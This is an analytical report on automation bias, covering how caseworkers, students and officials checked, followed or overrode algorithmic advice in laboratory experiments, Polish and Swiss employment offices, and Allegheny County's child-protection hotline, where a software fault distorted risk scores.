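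Everyone had trained for several hours and passed a test on how to identify the faults. The researchers warned the students with the aid to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. For most faults, this meant opening two to four readings. In the main part of the experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which the readings clearly contradicted.

Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 correctly identified the same fault, though by then they had also had more practice finding faults themselves. The second experiment used 88 other students, all with the most automated version of the aid, and half of them had already seen it make a mistake.

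| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 (43%) | 11 (12.5%) |
| Followed it without opening every necessary reading | 7 | 6 |
| Followed it after opening every necessary reading | 11 | 5 |

In the first experiment, 61% of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. A more useful figure is the share of people who opened every necessary reading and still followed the machine, which was at least 31%. This minimum assumes that all 24 students who caught the error had opened every necessary reading, which would make 35 people who had done so, including the 11 who followed the machine. If some of the 24 caught the error after a partial check, the share is higher. The same calculation for the second experiment gives a minimum of only 6%.

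In earlier studies by the Berlin researchers, between about 20% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey add in *Misuse of automation* that up to half of those who did had looked up all the information they needed. The groups were small and the range is wide, so these figures can't be used to predict how many wrong scores a hotline would catch. But they show that a log of opened documents doesn't prove the check was effective.

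### Attention or discounting

A person who opens a reading that contradicts the machine and still follows the machine has probably done one of two things. They may have noticed the conflict and decided that the machine was more likely to be right, which researchers call discounting, or they may have looked at the reading without taking it in. An agency would need a different remedy for each problem. Better evidence about the tool's error rate might help staff who discount the record, but it would do little for staff who never notice a conflict.

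Skitka used a written scenario to test whether people dismiss gauge readings that contradict a computer. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each time knowing exactly how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average they showed no preference for the computer and generally chose the more reliable source, though some individuals consistently leaned toward the computer and others toward the gauges. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably followed wrong prompts because they failed to check the instruments, not because they checked and dismissed them.

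The Berlin experiments suggest that Skitka was right about discounting, but that failure to check is only part of the problem. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something looked odd. Those who followed it spent no more time than they had when the aid was right. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as the student had decided and asked what the readings had shown. Of the five students who had opened everything and still followed the aid, only one could report the contradictory information correctly, and he could give no clear reason for his choice. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Of the 77 students who caught the error, all but 4 could recall everything they had checked.

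Manzey's team calls this "looking but not seeing" and compares it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The evidence comes from very few people, and a memory test can't fully separate a failure to notice from a failure to remember. Still, three of the four wrong answers matched the machine's diagnosis, which suggests that these students may have seen, or remembered seeing, what the aid led them to expect.

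In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that most automation bias comes from people paying less attention when a machine is usually right, since they have little reason to check it closely. They check less, or with less thought, and usually nothing bad happens, which reinforces the habit until the machine makes a mistake. The review found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

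The second Berlin experiment supports only part of this account. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses followed the wrong one about as often (5 of 44) as students who had seen 5 (6 of 44), so there was no sign that good performance gradually makes people careless. A few hours may be too short to reveal such a habit, though. Seeing the aid fail once had a much clearer effect. Of the 44 students who had already seen a failure, 2 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Those who had seen a failure slowly regained trust in the aid as it got further diagnoses right, but they kept checking more thoroughly. Letting staff discover a mistake for themselves may therefore be more useful than general warnings.

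In the first experiment, students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work, completing 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex. Checking a social services file could take far more than four steps.

Limiting the aid to supplying information did not help either. One version gave a diagnosis and left the response to the student, a second also listed the actions to take, and a third carried them out once the student agreed. They misled 6, 7 and 5 students respectively, out of 14 in each group. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and some earlier experiments did find more errors with aids that recommended an action. In one, by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft performed worse when given wrong information, and worse still when given a wrong recommendation.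 On this evidence, choosing a tool that summarises rather than one that recommends might reduce the risk for an agency but would not remove it.

All the Berlin students with an aid saw its diagnosis before they opened any readings. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that reading the records is not enough to prevent automation bias, but they don't test whether reading them first is enough. The unaided students' success shows that people could find the fault from the readings alone. Nobody then showed them the wrong diagnosis, so we don't know how many would have abandoned a correct answer.

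### Public officials and selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in a public-sector setting. They gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no evidence of automation bias.

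This result conflicts with the cockpit results less than it seems to. Skitka compared people who had a machine's advice with people who had none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine's advice with a person's. Participants could have given far too much weight to both predictions, and the comparison would still have shown no difference. The result is a reason to doubt that officials defer to computers more than to people, but it doesn't show that they notice when a computer is wrong. If people give too much weight to any confident advice, a colleague's summary of a file might mislead a caseworker just as easily.

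A second study, also with members of the public, varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

Selective adherence would not show up in an overall rate of agreement or error detection. In an invented example, a hotline's tool wrongly flags 100 majority families and 100 minority families as high risk. Screeners who catch 70 of the errors in the first group and 30 in the second have the same overall detection rate as screeners who catch 50 in each. Reading the file may not correct this disparity, because a screener who already finds the score plausible has less reason to look for evidence against it.

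The third study is the most relevant to social services because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They too followed the algorithm no more than the human expert, but they did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they can't confirm it without a comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Officials might also differ from the public for other reasons, such as training. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from ordinary citizens, and it is uncertain how far it applies to officials.

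### Caseworkers and language models

Caseworkers now ask chatbots questions as well as receiving scores. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to the US food assistance programme SNAP, cites a randomised trial which found that chatbots built on large language models can help caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots are accurate. An agency also needs to know how often a wrong suggestion leads caseworkers to get a question wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own, and whether having the rules open in front of them prevents these errors.

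To find out, researchers would need to give three groups of caseworkers the same questions, one with no suggestion, one with a correct suggestion and one with a wrong one, and log who consulted the rules and when. Such experiments with real caseworkers are still rare, and the experiments with pilots and engineering students remain the best evidence on what people do when they have both a wrong answer and the correct data in front of them.

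Questions about benefit rules are fairly similar to the tasks in a simulated cockpit because the caseworker can look up the answer before deciding. One example is whether a student with a part-time job qualifies for food assistance. Much of the work in child protection involves questions that can't be settled this way.

### Does this carry over to child protection?

Before shutting down an engine, a pilot can check the gauges to find out whether it is on fire. Molly, the London social worker from the earlier example, has no equally conclusive check on the low risk score for the girl with bruises, because the score is a prediction about whether the girl will be hurt next year. The health visitor's note about the former partner is a reason to think that the score is too low, but Molly has to judge how strong a reason it is.

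This probably makes discounting much more common than it was in the laboratory. Manzey's students had no good reason to prefer the aid's diagnosis to a reading that plainly contradicted it, so it is unsurprising that only one of them knowingly did. A case note can be out of date, or based on something a neighbour said. Molly could read it carefully, see that it conflicts with the score, and sensibly give the score more weight, but she could also do this too often. Skitka's scenario showed that people can weigh two sources well when they know how reliable each one is, but nobody can give Molly a figure for the reliability of a health visitor's note.

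A complete check is also harder to define for a family's records. Manzey's team could list in advance the readings that would settle each diagnosis, so they knew that 11 students had opened all of them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of a large Canadian child welfare agency, used language models to compare the goals in families' service plans with caseworkers' daily notes. The models could trace broad themes, but they could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the goals, especially in complex cases. The researchers attribute this to the professional discretion that the task requires. Newer models may do better. But if deciding which notes matter takes discretion, two good caseworkers may disagree, and a log of opened notes would be even weaker evidence than a log of opened readings.

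People may also do better in the laboratory than they would on a hotline because they get clearer feedback. In the Berlin simulation, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, and a single visible failure made the students much more careful. Caseworkers have few chances to see a failure. When Molly closes a report, she may never learn what happened to the child.

Other differences favour the caseworker. Students with an aid took 20 to 30 seconds on average to identify a fault, whereas a typical report in Allegheny County takes 30 to 60 minutes of work. People are also more likely to notice a sentence about a violent man who has moved back into the house than a low number on a flow meter. Molly also has 15 years of experience, although the false fire alarm misled pilots who were experienced too.

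The experiments therefore apply best to machine errors that someone could catch from what was in the file at the time, such as a fact missing from a summary or a risk score based on another person's jail record. A screener who opened the correct record would be in much the same position as Manzey's students, with a machine's answer on the screen and the means to correct it one click away.

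## Employment offices in Poland and Switzerland: overrides and ignored advice

Unlike laboratory researchers, employment offices usually don't know which of the software's answers are wrong, but some can count how often their staff depart from its advice. Polish staff hardly ever did so between 2014 and 2019, while Swiss staff in a 2005 trial almost entirely ignored the advice. The Polish case looks like automation bias and the Swiss one like under-reliance, but the rates alone can't establish either.

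### How Poland sorted the unemployed

From 2014, every local employment office in Poland had to put each unemployed person into one of three "profiles". A counsellor interviewed the person and completed a computer questionnaire with 24 questions. The software took eight answers, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, from the office's register. The counsellor chose the other 16 from lists of preset options. The labour ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the person they were interviewing, in case people gave false answers to get more help.

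Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant worse prospects. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the maximum was 155 points, and a total above 22 put a person in the second profile and above 59 in the third. Someone who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, and another 4 if she said she would not have registered if she had already been insured. If she also thought the office was responsible for finding her work, she received 7 more. These three answers added 15 points, although none concerned her skills or experience. Women also received one point because of their sex.

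People in the first profile mostly got help finding vacancies. Those in the second could apply for the widest range of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile. They could get only outsourced services and special programmes that the offices seldom ran, though they kept their free health insurance without having to look for work. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

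The software did not estimate anyone's chance of finding a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, show from ministry documents that officials adjusted the scoring to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. The officials later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed.

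### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

Counsellors who disagreed with the software could choose a different profile, but they rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the ministry put the share of changed profiles at 0.58% in a 2015 letter to the directors of the employment offices. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give the rate as "below 4 per cent", which may cover a longer period.

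Making a change took effort and carried some risk. The counsellor had to type a justification, and she saw a warning that the system recorded every change. The ministry could check these records later. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 they had an average of 234 unemployed people each, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer.

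Moving someone out of the third profile could also give the counsellor more work afterward. Counsellors in one office saw people in that profile as rarely as twice a year, and people in the second as often as once a week. One counsellor said an advantage of the third profile was that "I don't have to take care of them". She thought many of these people did not want a job or were too ill to take one, and that her time was better spent on those she could help.

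There is little sign that counsellors accepted the profiles because they trusted them. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centre staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and attribute the reluctance partly to ministry policy and conditions in the offices. *How Context Matters* argues that earlier research on over-reliance concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected such pressures. A counsellor who sees that a profile is wrong and leaves it alone to avoid trouble has a different problem from the Berlin students who overlooked a reading. More time with the records would help her only if acting on what she found also became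 easier.

The 0.58% also leaves out changes that counsellors made without using the override. The questionnaire offered 22 reasons why a person might find it hard to take up work, but homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors ticked the nearest option, such as "too much competition", or made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that some clerks treated the computer as the final authority, while others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. If a counsellor did this by choosing different answers, the system would have recorded full agreement with its result.

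In principle, Polish offices met the strongest version of the safeguard, because the counsellor heard the person's answers before the software produced a profile. But she had only a few minutes, and she spent them fitting answers into categories rather than deciding what help the person needed. She also supplied two-thirds of the data. If she mistook a shy man for an unmotivated one, her mistake affected his score, and the profile would then seem to confirm her impression.

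Profiling ended for other reasons. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, won a court case in 2016 to obtain the scoring rules. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data were involved, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The Supreme Audit Office also found that excluding people in the third profile from most help was discriminatory. Profiling had become a routine procedure by the time the government abolished it in June 2019, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*.

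### A Swiss trial of advice that staff could ignore

Swiss caseworkers had far more freedom. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, ran a randomised trial in 21 employment offices from May or June to December 2005. The caseworkers decided whether to send a jobseeker on a language course, a computer course or some other programme, and jobseekers who refused could lose their benefits. Earlier studies had suggested that caseworkers chose programmes no better than random assignment would.

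The researchers built a statistical model from the records of 460,442 people who registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. It predicted how many months of stable employment each current jobseeker would have in the next year if they started each type of programme, or none for now. In one example, the prediction was 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job search or personality course. The screen showed the best options in green and the worst in red, and the researchers updated the predictions every two weeks.

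Behncke and colleagues randomly chose 146 caseworkers to receive the predictions and 137 to work without them. Randomising by caseworker instead of by jobseeker reduced the risk that a caseworker would apply what they learned from one client's predictions to another client. The caseworkers who received predictions had 18,713 jobseekers, and the others had 16,677. Behncke and colleagues also calculated predictions for the second group's jobseekers but kept them hidden, to measure how often caseworkers would agree with the model by coincidence.

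| | Caseworkers with predictions | Caseworkers without |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the top-rated programme within 90 days | 12% | 12% |
| Chose any programme in the best group within 90 days | 29% | 29% |

(These figures exclude Geneva, where caseworkers hardly looked at the predictions and the two groups of jobseekers turned out not to be comparable.)

The predictions had no measurable effect on caseworkers' choices. Those choices matched the top recommendation for about one jobseeker in eight, and without the second group, an evaluator might have concluded that caseworkers were following the recommendation in those cases. Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of jobseekers, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. But if opening a prediction had made a caseworker 10 percentage points more likely to choose the top-rated programme, the match rate for the whole group would have been nearly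 4 points higher than the other group's (0.37 × 10). There was no such difference, so even the caseworkers who looked at the predictions seem to have disregarded them.

Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers were too confident in their own experience, or saw the system as a threat to their independence. The trial would have understated any such hostility, because the researchers excluded caseworkers who said beforehand that they did not want to take part. Some may also have disagreed with the model's aim. In a survey about their main goal for low-skilled clients, only about 25% of Swiss caseworkers chose getting them back to work quickly, the aim that Swiss law emphasises. Around 40% chose improving the client's personal situation, which the model did not measure.

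### What it cost to disagree

| | Poland | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| If the caseworker did nothing | The software's profile stood | No programme followed from the prediction |
| Work needed to accept the advice | None | Log in, open the prediction and assign the programme |
| Work needed to reject it | Written justification, open to inspection | None |

In both countries, most caseworkers did whatever took the least work. That fits the idea that caseworkers override less often when it takes more effort, but it doesn't prove it, because the countries also differed in their laws, caseloads and software. A proper test would randomly vary whether staff have to justify an override and keep everything else the same.

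*Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a study of homelessness services, suggests something similar. It treats caseworkers' overrides as a limited resource. By default, a household goes to an emergency shelter, but a caseworker can override this and give it one of the scarce places in transitional housing. In the model, a caseworker needs a less compelling reason to override when places are open, because each override then has less of a downside and attracts less scrutiny. An agency's override rate could therefore rise or fall with the number of empty beds, even if the default's accuracy and the staff's skill stayed the same.

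Requiring a reason for each override may discourage overrides based on a whim or a dislike of the client, and it gives auditors something to examine. But it also discourages a busy caseworker who has a good reason and no time to write it down. Child protection agencies that require a supervisor's approval face the same trade-off. An agency could make accepting and rejecting the advice take similar effort by asking for a sentence of explanation in both cases, although caseworkers with five-minute interviews would soon write a stock sentence.

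Behncke and colleagues instead propose paying caseworkers a bonus for following the advice during a pilot. This makes sense as a way to test whether the advice works, but it would be risky as a permanent policy because staff would lose money whenever they corrected an error.

### Why the rates don't settle the matter

The override rate does not show how many of the software's errors counsellors correct. Suppose Polish counsellors profile 10,000 people and change 58 of the profiles, a rate of 0.58%, and that all 58 changes are correct. If the software misplaced 60 people, the counsellors have corrected almost every error, but if it misplaced 2,000, they have left 1,942 uncorrected. The rate would also be 0.58% if they had changed 58 correct profiles to wrong ones.

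The ministry's change to the scoring gives a rough idea of which case is more likely. If each person has one right profile, anyone whose profile differed between the two versions was in the wrong one under at least one of them. More than 10% of people were affected, so at least one version must have misplaced 5% or more. If that version was in use when the ministry counted the overrides, counsellors officially corrected no more than about 12% of its errors (0.58% ÷ 5%), though they may have corrected others by adjusting the answers. The assumption that each person has one right profile is open to question, because the tool did not predict anything that later events could confirm. But without a right profile, it is hard to see what counsellors were supposed to be checking.

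Poland also had no comparison group like the Swiss one, so it is unclear how often counsellors would have chosen the same profiles without the software.

The Swiss trial could not show whether following the advice would have helped, because the advice did not change which programmes people attended. The predictions may have been good, in which case ignoring them kept some people out of work for longer than necessary, or they may have been poor for the people whom caseworkers knew well.

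### Comparing overrides with what happened next

Swedish researchers have come closer to an answer by comparing caseworkers' overrides with jobseekers' later employment. In 2020 Sweden's Public Employment Service launched Prepare and Match, a scheme in which jobseekers get training or guidance from a provider of their choice. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* reports that caseworkers see an automated recommendation on whether a jobseeker should have a place. The decision depends largely on this recommendation, but caseworkers can override it.

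Caseworkers probably deviate from the recommendation in unusual cases, so comparing people whose caseworkers followed it with people whose caseworkers did not would be misleading. Rambjer, an economist at Uppsala University, avoids this problem by using the service's booking system, which assigns a caseworker more or less at random after a jobseeker chooses a meeting time. Some caseworkers deviate more often than others, so similar jobseekers have different chances of an override. Rambjer also reconstructs which places the algorithm would have given out on its own.

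The caseworkers' deviations from the algorithm made the allocation match need less closely and lowered employment rates. Caseworkers could have improved on the algorithm by taking into account some of the government's wider aims, which were in tension with its design. Errors in predicting who needed help did not fully explain the poorer match.

This is much better evidence than an override rate, and it gives reason to doubt that frequent overrides prove careful oversight. But it is an average, so it could include a minority of good decisions. A caseworker who deviates because a jobseeker has just told her about an illness may be right even if most of her colleagues' deviations do harm. IFAU's *Prediction versus discretion* describes a similar Swedish research project whose data include caseworkers' stated reasons for deviating. Researchers could use these to test whether overrides based on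 information the software did not have turn out better than the rest.

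## Allegheny County: wrong risk scores shown beside correct records

Unlike most agencies, Allegheny County knows which of its risk scores were wrong. From August 2016, its child protection hotline used a risk score that a software fault often distorted, but the database that screeners searched still held the correct records. The county later recalculated the scores, so researchers could compare the scores screeners saw with the correct ones.

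### Two models and one number

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool contained two statistical models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the hotline screened the report out, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the hotline screened the report in (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). Each model converted its prediction into a rank from 1 to 20, with 20 for the highest 5% of predicted risks.

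The screener saw a single score, the highest that either model gave to any child on the report. Suppose a report concerns two brothers. The older scores 4 for a new report and 16 for removal, and the younger scores 11 and 7. The screen shows 16 and labels it high risk, as it does any score of 15 or more. If either boy scored 18 or more for removal, the report would also get the "mandatory" label, which only a supervisor could override. A score of 19 for a new report would not trigger that label, so two reports showing the same score could carry different labels.

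According to *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), the tool did not use the caller's allegations until 2018, when the county added broad categories of allegation. Before then, the score reflected the family's recorded past, and the screener had to weigh it against the call.

### Zeros in place of a family's history

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that when a screener ran the tool, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero. In an invented example, a mother's file contains four earlier reports of neglect. The tool counts none of them and displays a score of 12, when it should display 18 and the mandatory label. A screener who has opened the file knows about all four reports, but nothing beside the score shows that the tool missed them.

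The zeros usually made scores too low. Some scores were too high, perhaps because certain predictors lower a family's score. A few of the differences were not errors. People's roles in a case can change, for example when the county identifies a different perpetrator, so the recalculated score sometimes used information that nobody had at the time.

In a later, longer version of the study, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that about 22% of 10,946 reports displayed the correct score, 53% a score that was too low and 24% one that was too high. The fault removed the mandatory label from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it. Most of the errors were small, though. Only 10% of the reports that should have been mandatory had scores that were wrong by more than 5 points.

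Accounts differ on how long the fault lasted. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, in their study on racial disparities, treat the scores as correct after December 2017. Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, say that the county fixed the fault in February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it. Even on the earlier date, the fault lasted for more than a year. Staff may have corrected many individual decisions in that time, but this did not quickly alert the county that its software was broken.

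### How staff treated the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out families already under investigation and calls that the county had to investigate by law, including those about bodily injury. The data would therefore not include a report like the one about the girl with bruises.

| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports shown as mandatory | 66% |
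| Reports wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Among reports with the same displayed score, staff investigated about twice as many of those whose score was too low, so they were not following the number alone. They also investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but only a very small fraction of those whose corrected score was that low. The tool still had some influence on them, whereas the Swiss caseworkers seem to have been unaffected by theirs. Before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterward they investigated 71%.

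The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The caseworkers who visit families do not see the score, so they were not following it, but they may have been influenced by the same family history as the screeners.

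Staff did less well when the score was too high. Below the top range, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct ones. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that underestimates may be easier to detect, or that staff would rather investigate a family needlessly than miss a child in danger. Noticing one serious entry that the score doesn't reflect is also easier than being sure that nothing in a long file justifies a high score.

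### What the longer version changed

The first version mostly compared percentages. For the longer version, Fogliato and colleagues used a regression that allowed for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Among reports with the same corrected score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A falsely low score is unlikely to make anyone keener to investigate, so the fault probably did not affect reports at random, and these children were probably at greater risk than even the corrected score indicated.

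This would make sense if the fault most distorted the scores of families with long histories, because reading a count as zero creates a larger error when the true count is high. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from a family's other data, but neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

It also makes the most reassuring result harder to interpret. In the longer version, staff investigated about 77% of the reports that should have been mandatory, whether or not the label appeared. The missing label could still have made a difference if the families who lost it were in more danger. Suppose staff would have investigated 85% of those families (an invented figure) if the screen had been correct. The fault would then have stopped some investigations, even though the two rates match.

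The 57% figure makes the evidence about wrongly added labels look much stronger than it is. The longer version contains only 41 such reports. If the first version had about as many, the margin of error around 57% would be roughly 15 percentage points, so the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be due to chance.

Fogliato and colleagues also compared these 41 reports with similar unlabelled reports, and this comparison suggests that the wrong labels did influence staff. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the wrong label, although the result missed the strict threshold they had set for statistical significance (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.01). These investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. Staff may have been somewhat sceptical of the wrong labels but still followed them too often. For instance, if staff would have investigated 40% of these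 reports without a label, a rate of 57% would be lower than for other labelled reports but still too high.

The longer version therefore concludes that staff largely avoided errors of omission but showed a slight tendency toward automation bias when the mandatory label appeared. Some screeners, like some Polish counsellors, may have recognised the error but decided that an override was not worth the trouble, which would not strictly be automation bias.

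### Did the records make the difference?

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original information was a key reason for the good results. Screeners heard the call, could look up the correct history in the database, and had time to do so. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw data without a score.

A further reason may be that the tool showed only a number, without the inputs behind it. If the screen had listed those inputs, someone might have noticed that a family well known to the agency had "0" beside its earlier reports. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that screeners might have trusted the list and not opened the original records, which would have made errors of omission more likely. A false zero in the list would have much the same effect as a fact missing from a summary, because screeners would think they already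 had the information they would otherwise look for in the file.

These explanations are plausible, but the study can't confirm them. Every screener had access to the records, so there is no comparison group without access. The researchers also had data on the decisions staff made but not on which documents they opened. Finally, many of the errors were small. A 15 shown instead of a 17 would still be a high score, for example, so staff could often reach the right decision without noticing anything wrong.

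The allegations made in the call are the most serious rival explanation. Since the score ignored them, a screener who never opened the database still had information that the tool lacked. Calls about families with long histories may also be more worrying. If a caller says that a mother has left her toddler alone again, a screener may decide to investigate without looking up the earlier reports.

In Cheng and Chouldechova's analysis of 14,475 reports, staff who saw the same displayed score were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate when that score was too low than when it was correct. The difference fell to 16 points once the researchers allowed for the month and the supervisor, and to 12 points when they also allowed for the recorded content of the call (the allegations, the type of caller, and the number, age and sex of the people involved). The remaining 12 points could come from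 the family's records, or from parts of the call that the data do not capture, such as the caller's tone.

Logs from the county's database could help separate the two. Researchers could take the reports in which the tool had treated a history as zero and check whether staff were more likely to investigate if the screener had opened that history. The comparison would be imperfect because screeners probably search more thoroughly after an alarming call, but it would provide more direct evidence than any of these studies.

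### Records first, then the score

The order of work in Allegheny was unusually favourable. According to Cheng and colleagues, the screener gathered information, assessed the risk and made a recommendation before running the tool. Kawakami and colleagues, and Cheng and Chouldechova, say the recommendation came after the score. All three accounts agree that the screener collected the information before running the tool, and some screeners told the county's evaluators the same.

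The students in the Berlin experiments worked in the opposite order, which may be one reason Allegheny's screeners coped better with wrong output. But the supervisor, who makes the final decision, receives a report that already includes the score. As far as these studies show, the county also kept no separate record of what each screener thought before running the tool, so nobody can calculate how often the score changed a correct judgment into a wrong one.

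Kawakami and colleagues, including Cheng and Stapleton, watched the work in July 2021, after the county had fixed the fault and introduced a new version of the tool. They interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. They listened to screeners take 32 calls, 7 of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

Screeners used to bet informally on what the score would be. One described researching a family, seeing a long history and guessing the number before it appeared. Guessing first could help screeners notice a wrong score, because they already had an expectation to compare it with. However, the game rewards people for predicting the tool's score, so someone who is good at it may learn to make the same mistakes as the tool.

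When the score seemed wrong, staff usually explained it with facts that the tool did not have. In one case they attributed a high score to the record of the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and overrode it. In another, the score was low, but they decided to investigate because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. They also discounted scores that seemed to reflect a custody dispute in which the parents kept reporting each other.

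A worker could read the records and still pay attention to only part of them. In a blog post with the same title as the paper by Cheng and colleagues, the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. This worker thought a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". This may be good judgment, since a model can give an old conviction too much weight, but it could also cause a screener to miss an old conviction for violence.

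Staff also misunderstood the tool in ways that could have led them to override correct scores. The county deliberately told them little about how it worked, in case they manipulated it. Many believed that a larger family always meant a higher score, although the number of children lowered it. One screener said that the allegations did not affect the score, then watched it rise after entering new ones. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 when nothing appeared to have changed. People who see such unexplained swings may start to ignore the score even when it is right.

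### Pressure to agree

Some staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they occasionally went along with a high score against their own judgment. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but some staff felt they had exceeded an unspoken one. "Someone's watching," one supervisor said. Staff also had to explain each override in writing. The tool's designers had intended this to prompt reflection, but staff found it tedious.

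The same form was supposed to let staff report scores that looked wrong. Those who used it said they either heard nothing or got an explanation of why the score was right, and some gave up. These interviews took place after the fault had ended, so they aren't evidence of why it lasted so long. But they show how staff could notice wrong scores without the agency finding out that its software is faulty.

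One worker also avoided entering too many allegations if they might raise the score unfairly. Like some Polish counsellors, this worker could change the result without recording an override. Leaving out allegations can correct a misleading score, but the next reader gets a less complete record.

### What staff did to racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions that staff made with those of an imaginary hotline that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They first found that the imaginary hotline would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, while the real gap was 9 points. The county then sent them better data, which they used in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The corrected figures are:

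| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff therefore produced a much smaller gap than the tool alone would have, but only a slightly smaller one than existed before the county had a tool. The imaginary rule is also somewhat unfavourable to the tool, because its cut-off of 15 gave the second-largest gap of the cut-offs from 10 to 20 that Cheng and colleagues tried, though they chose it because it matched the tool's own "high risk" label and gave an overall rate close to the real one.

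Most of the staff who spoke about race said they did not base decisions on it. Many thought the tool's scores were too high for families with a long record of using public services, and they disregarded such scores when the history seemed irrelevant. Because Black families have more of this recorded contact on average, ignoring it would narrow the gap. In one case, the tool gave a 20 to the family of a child who was already in custody. The screener wanted to close the report because an investigation would have achieved nothing. The tool may have calculated the 20 correctly, so the screener was questioning what the records meant rather than detecting an error.

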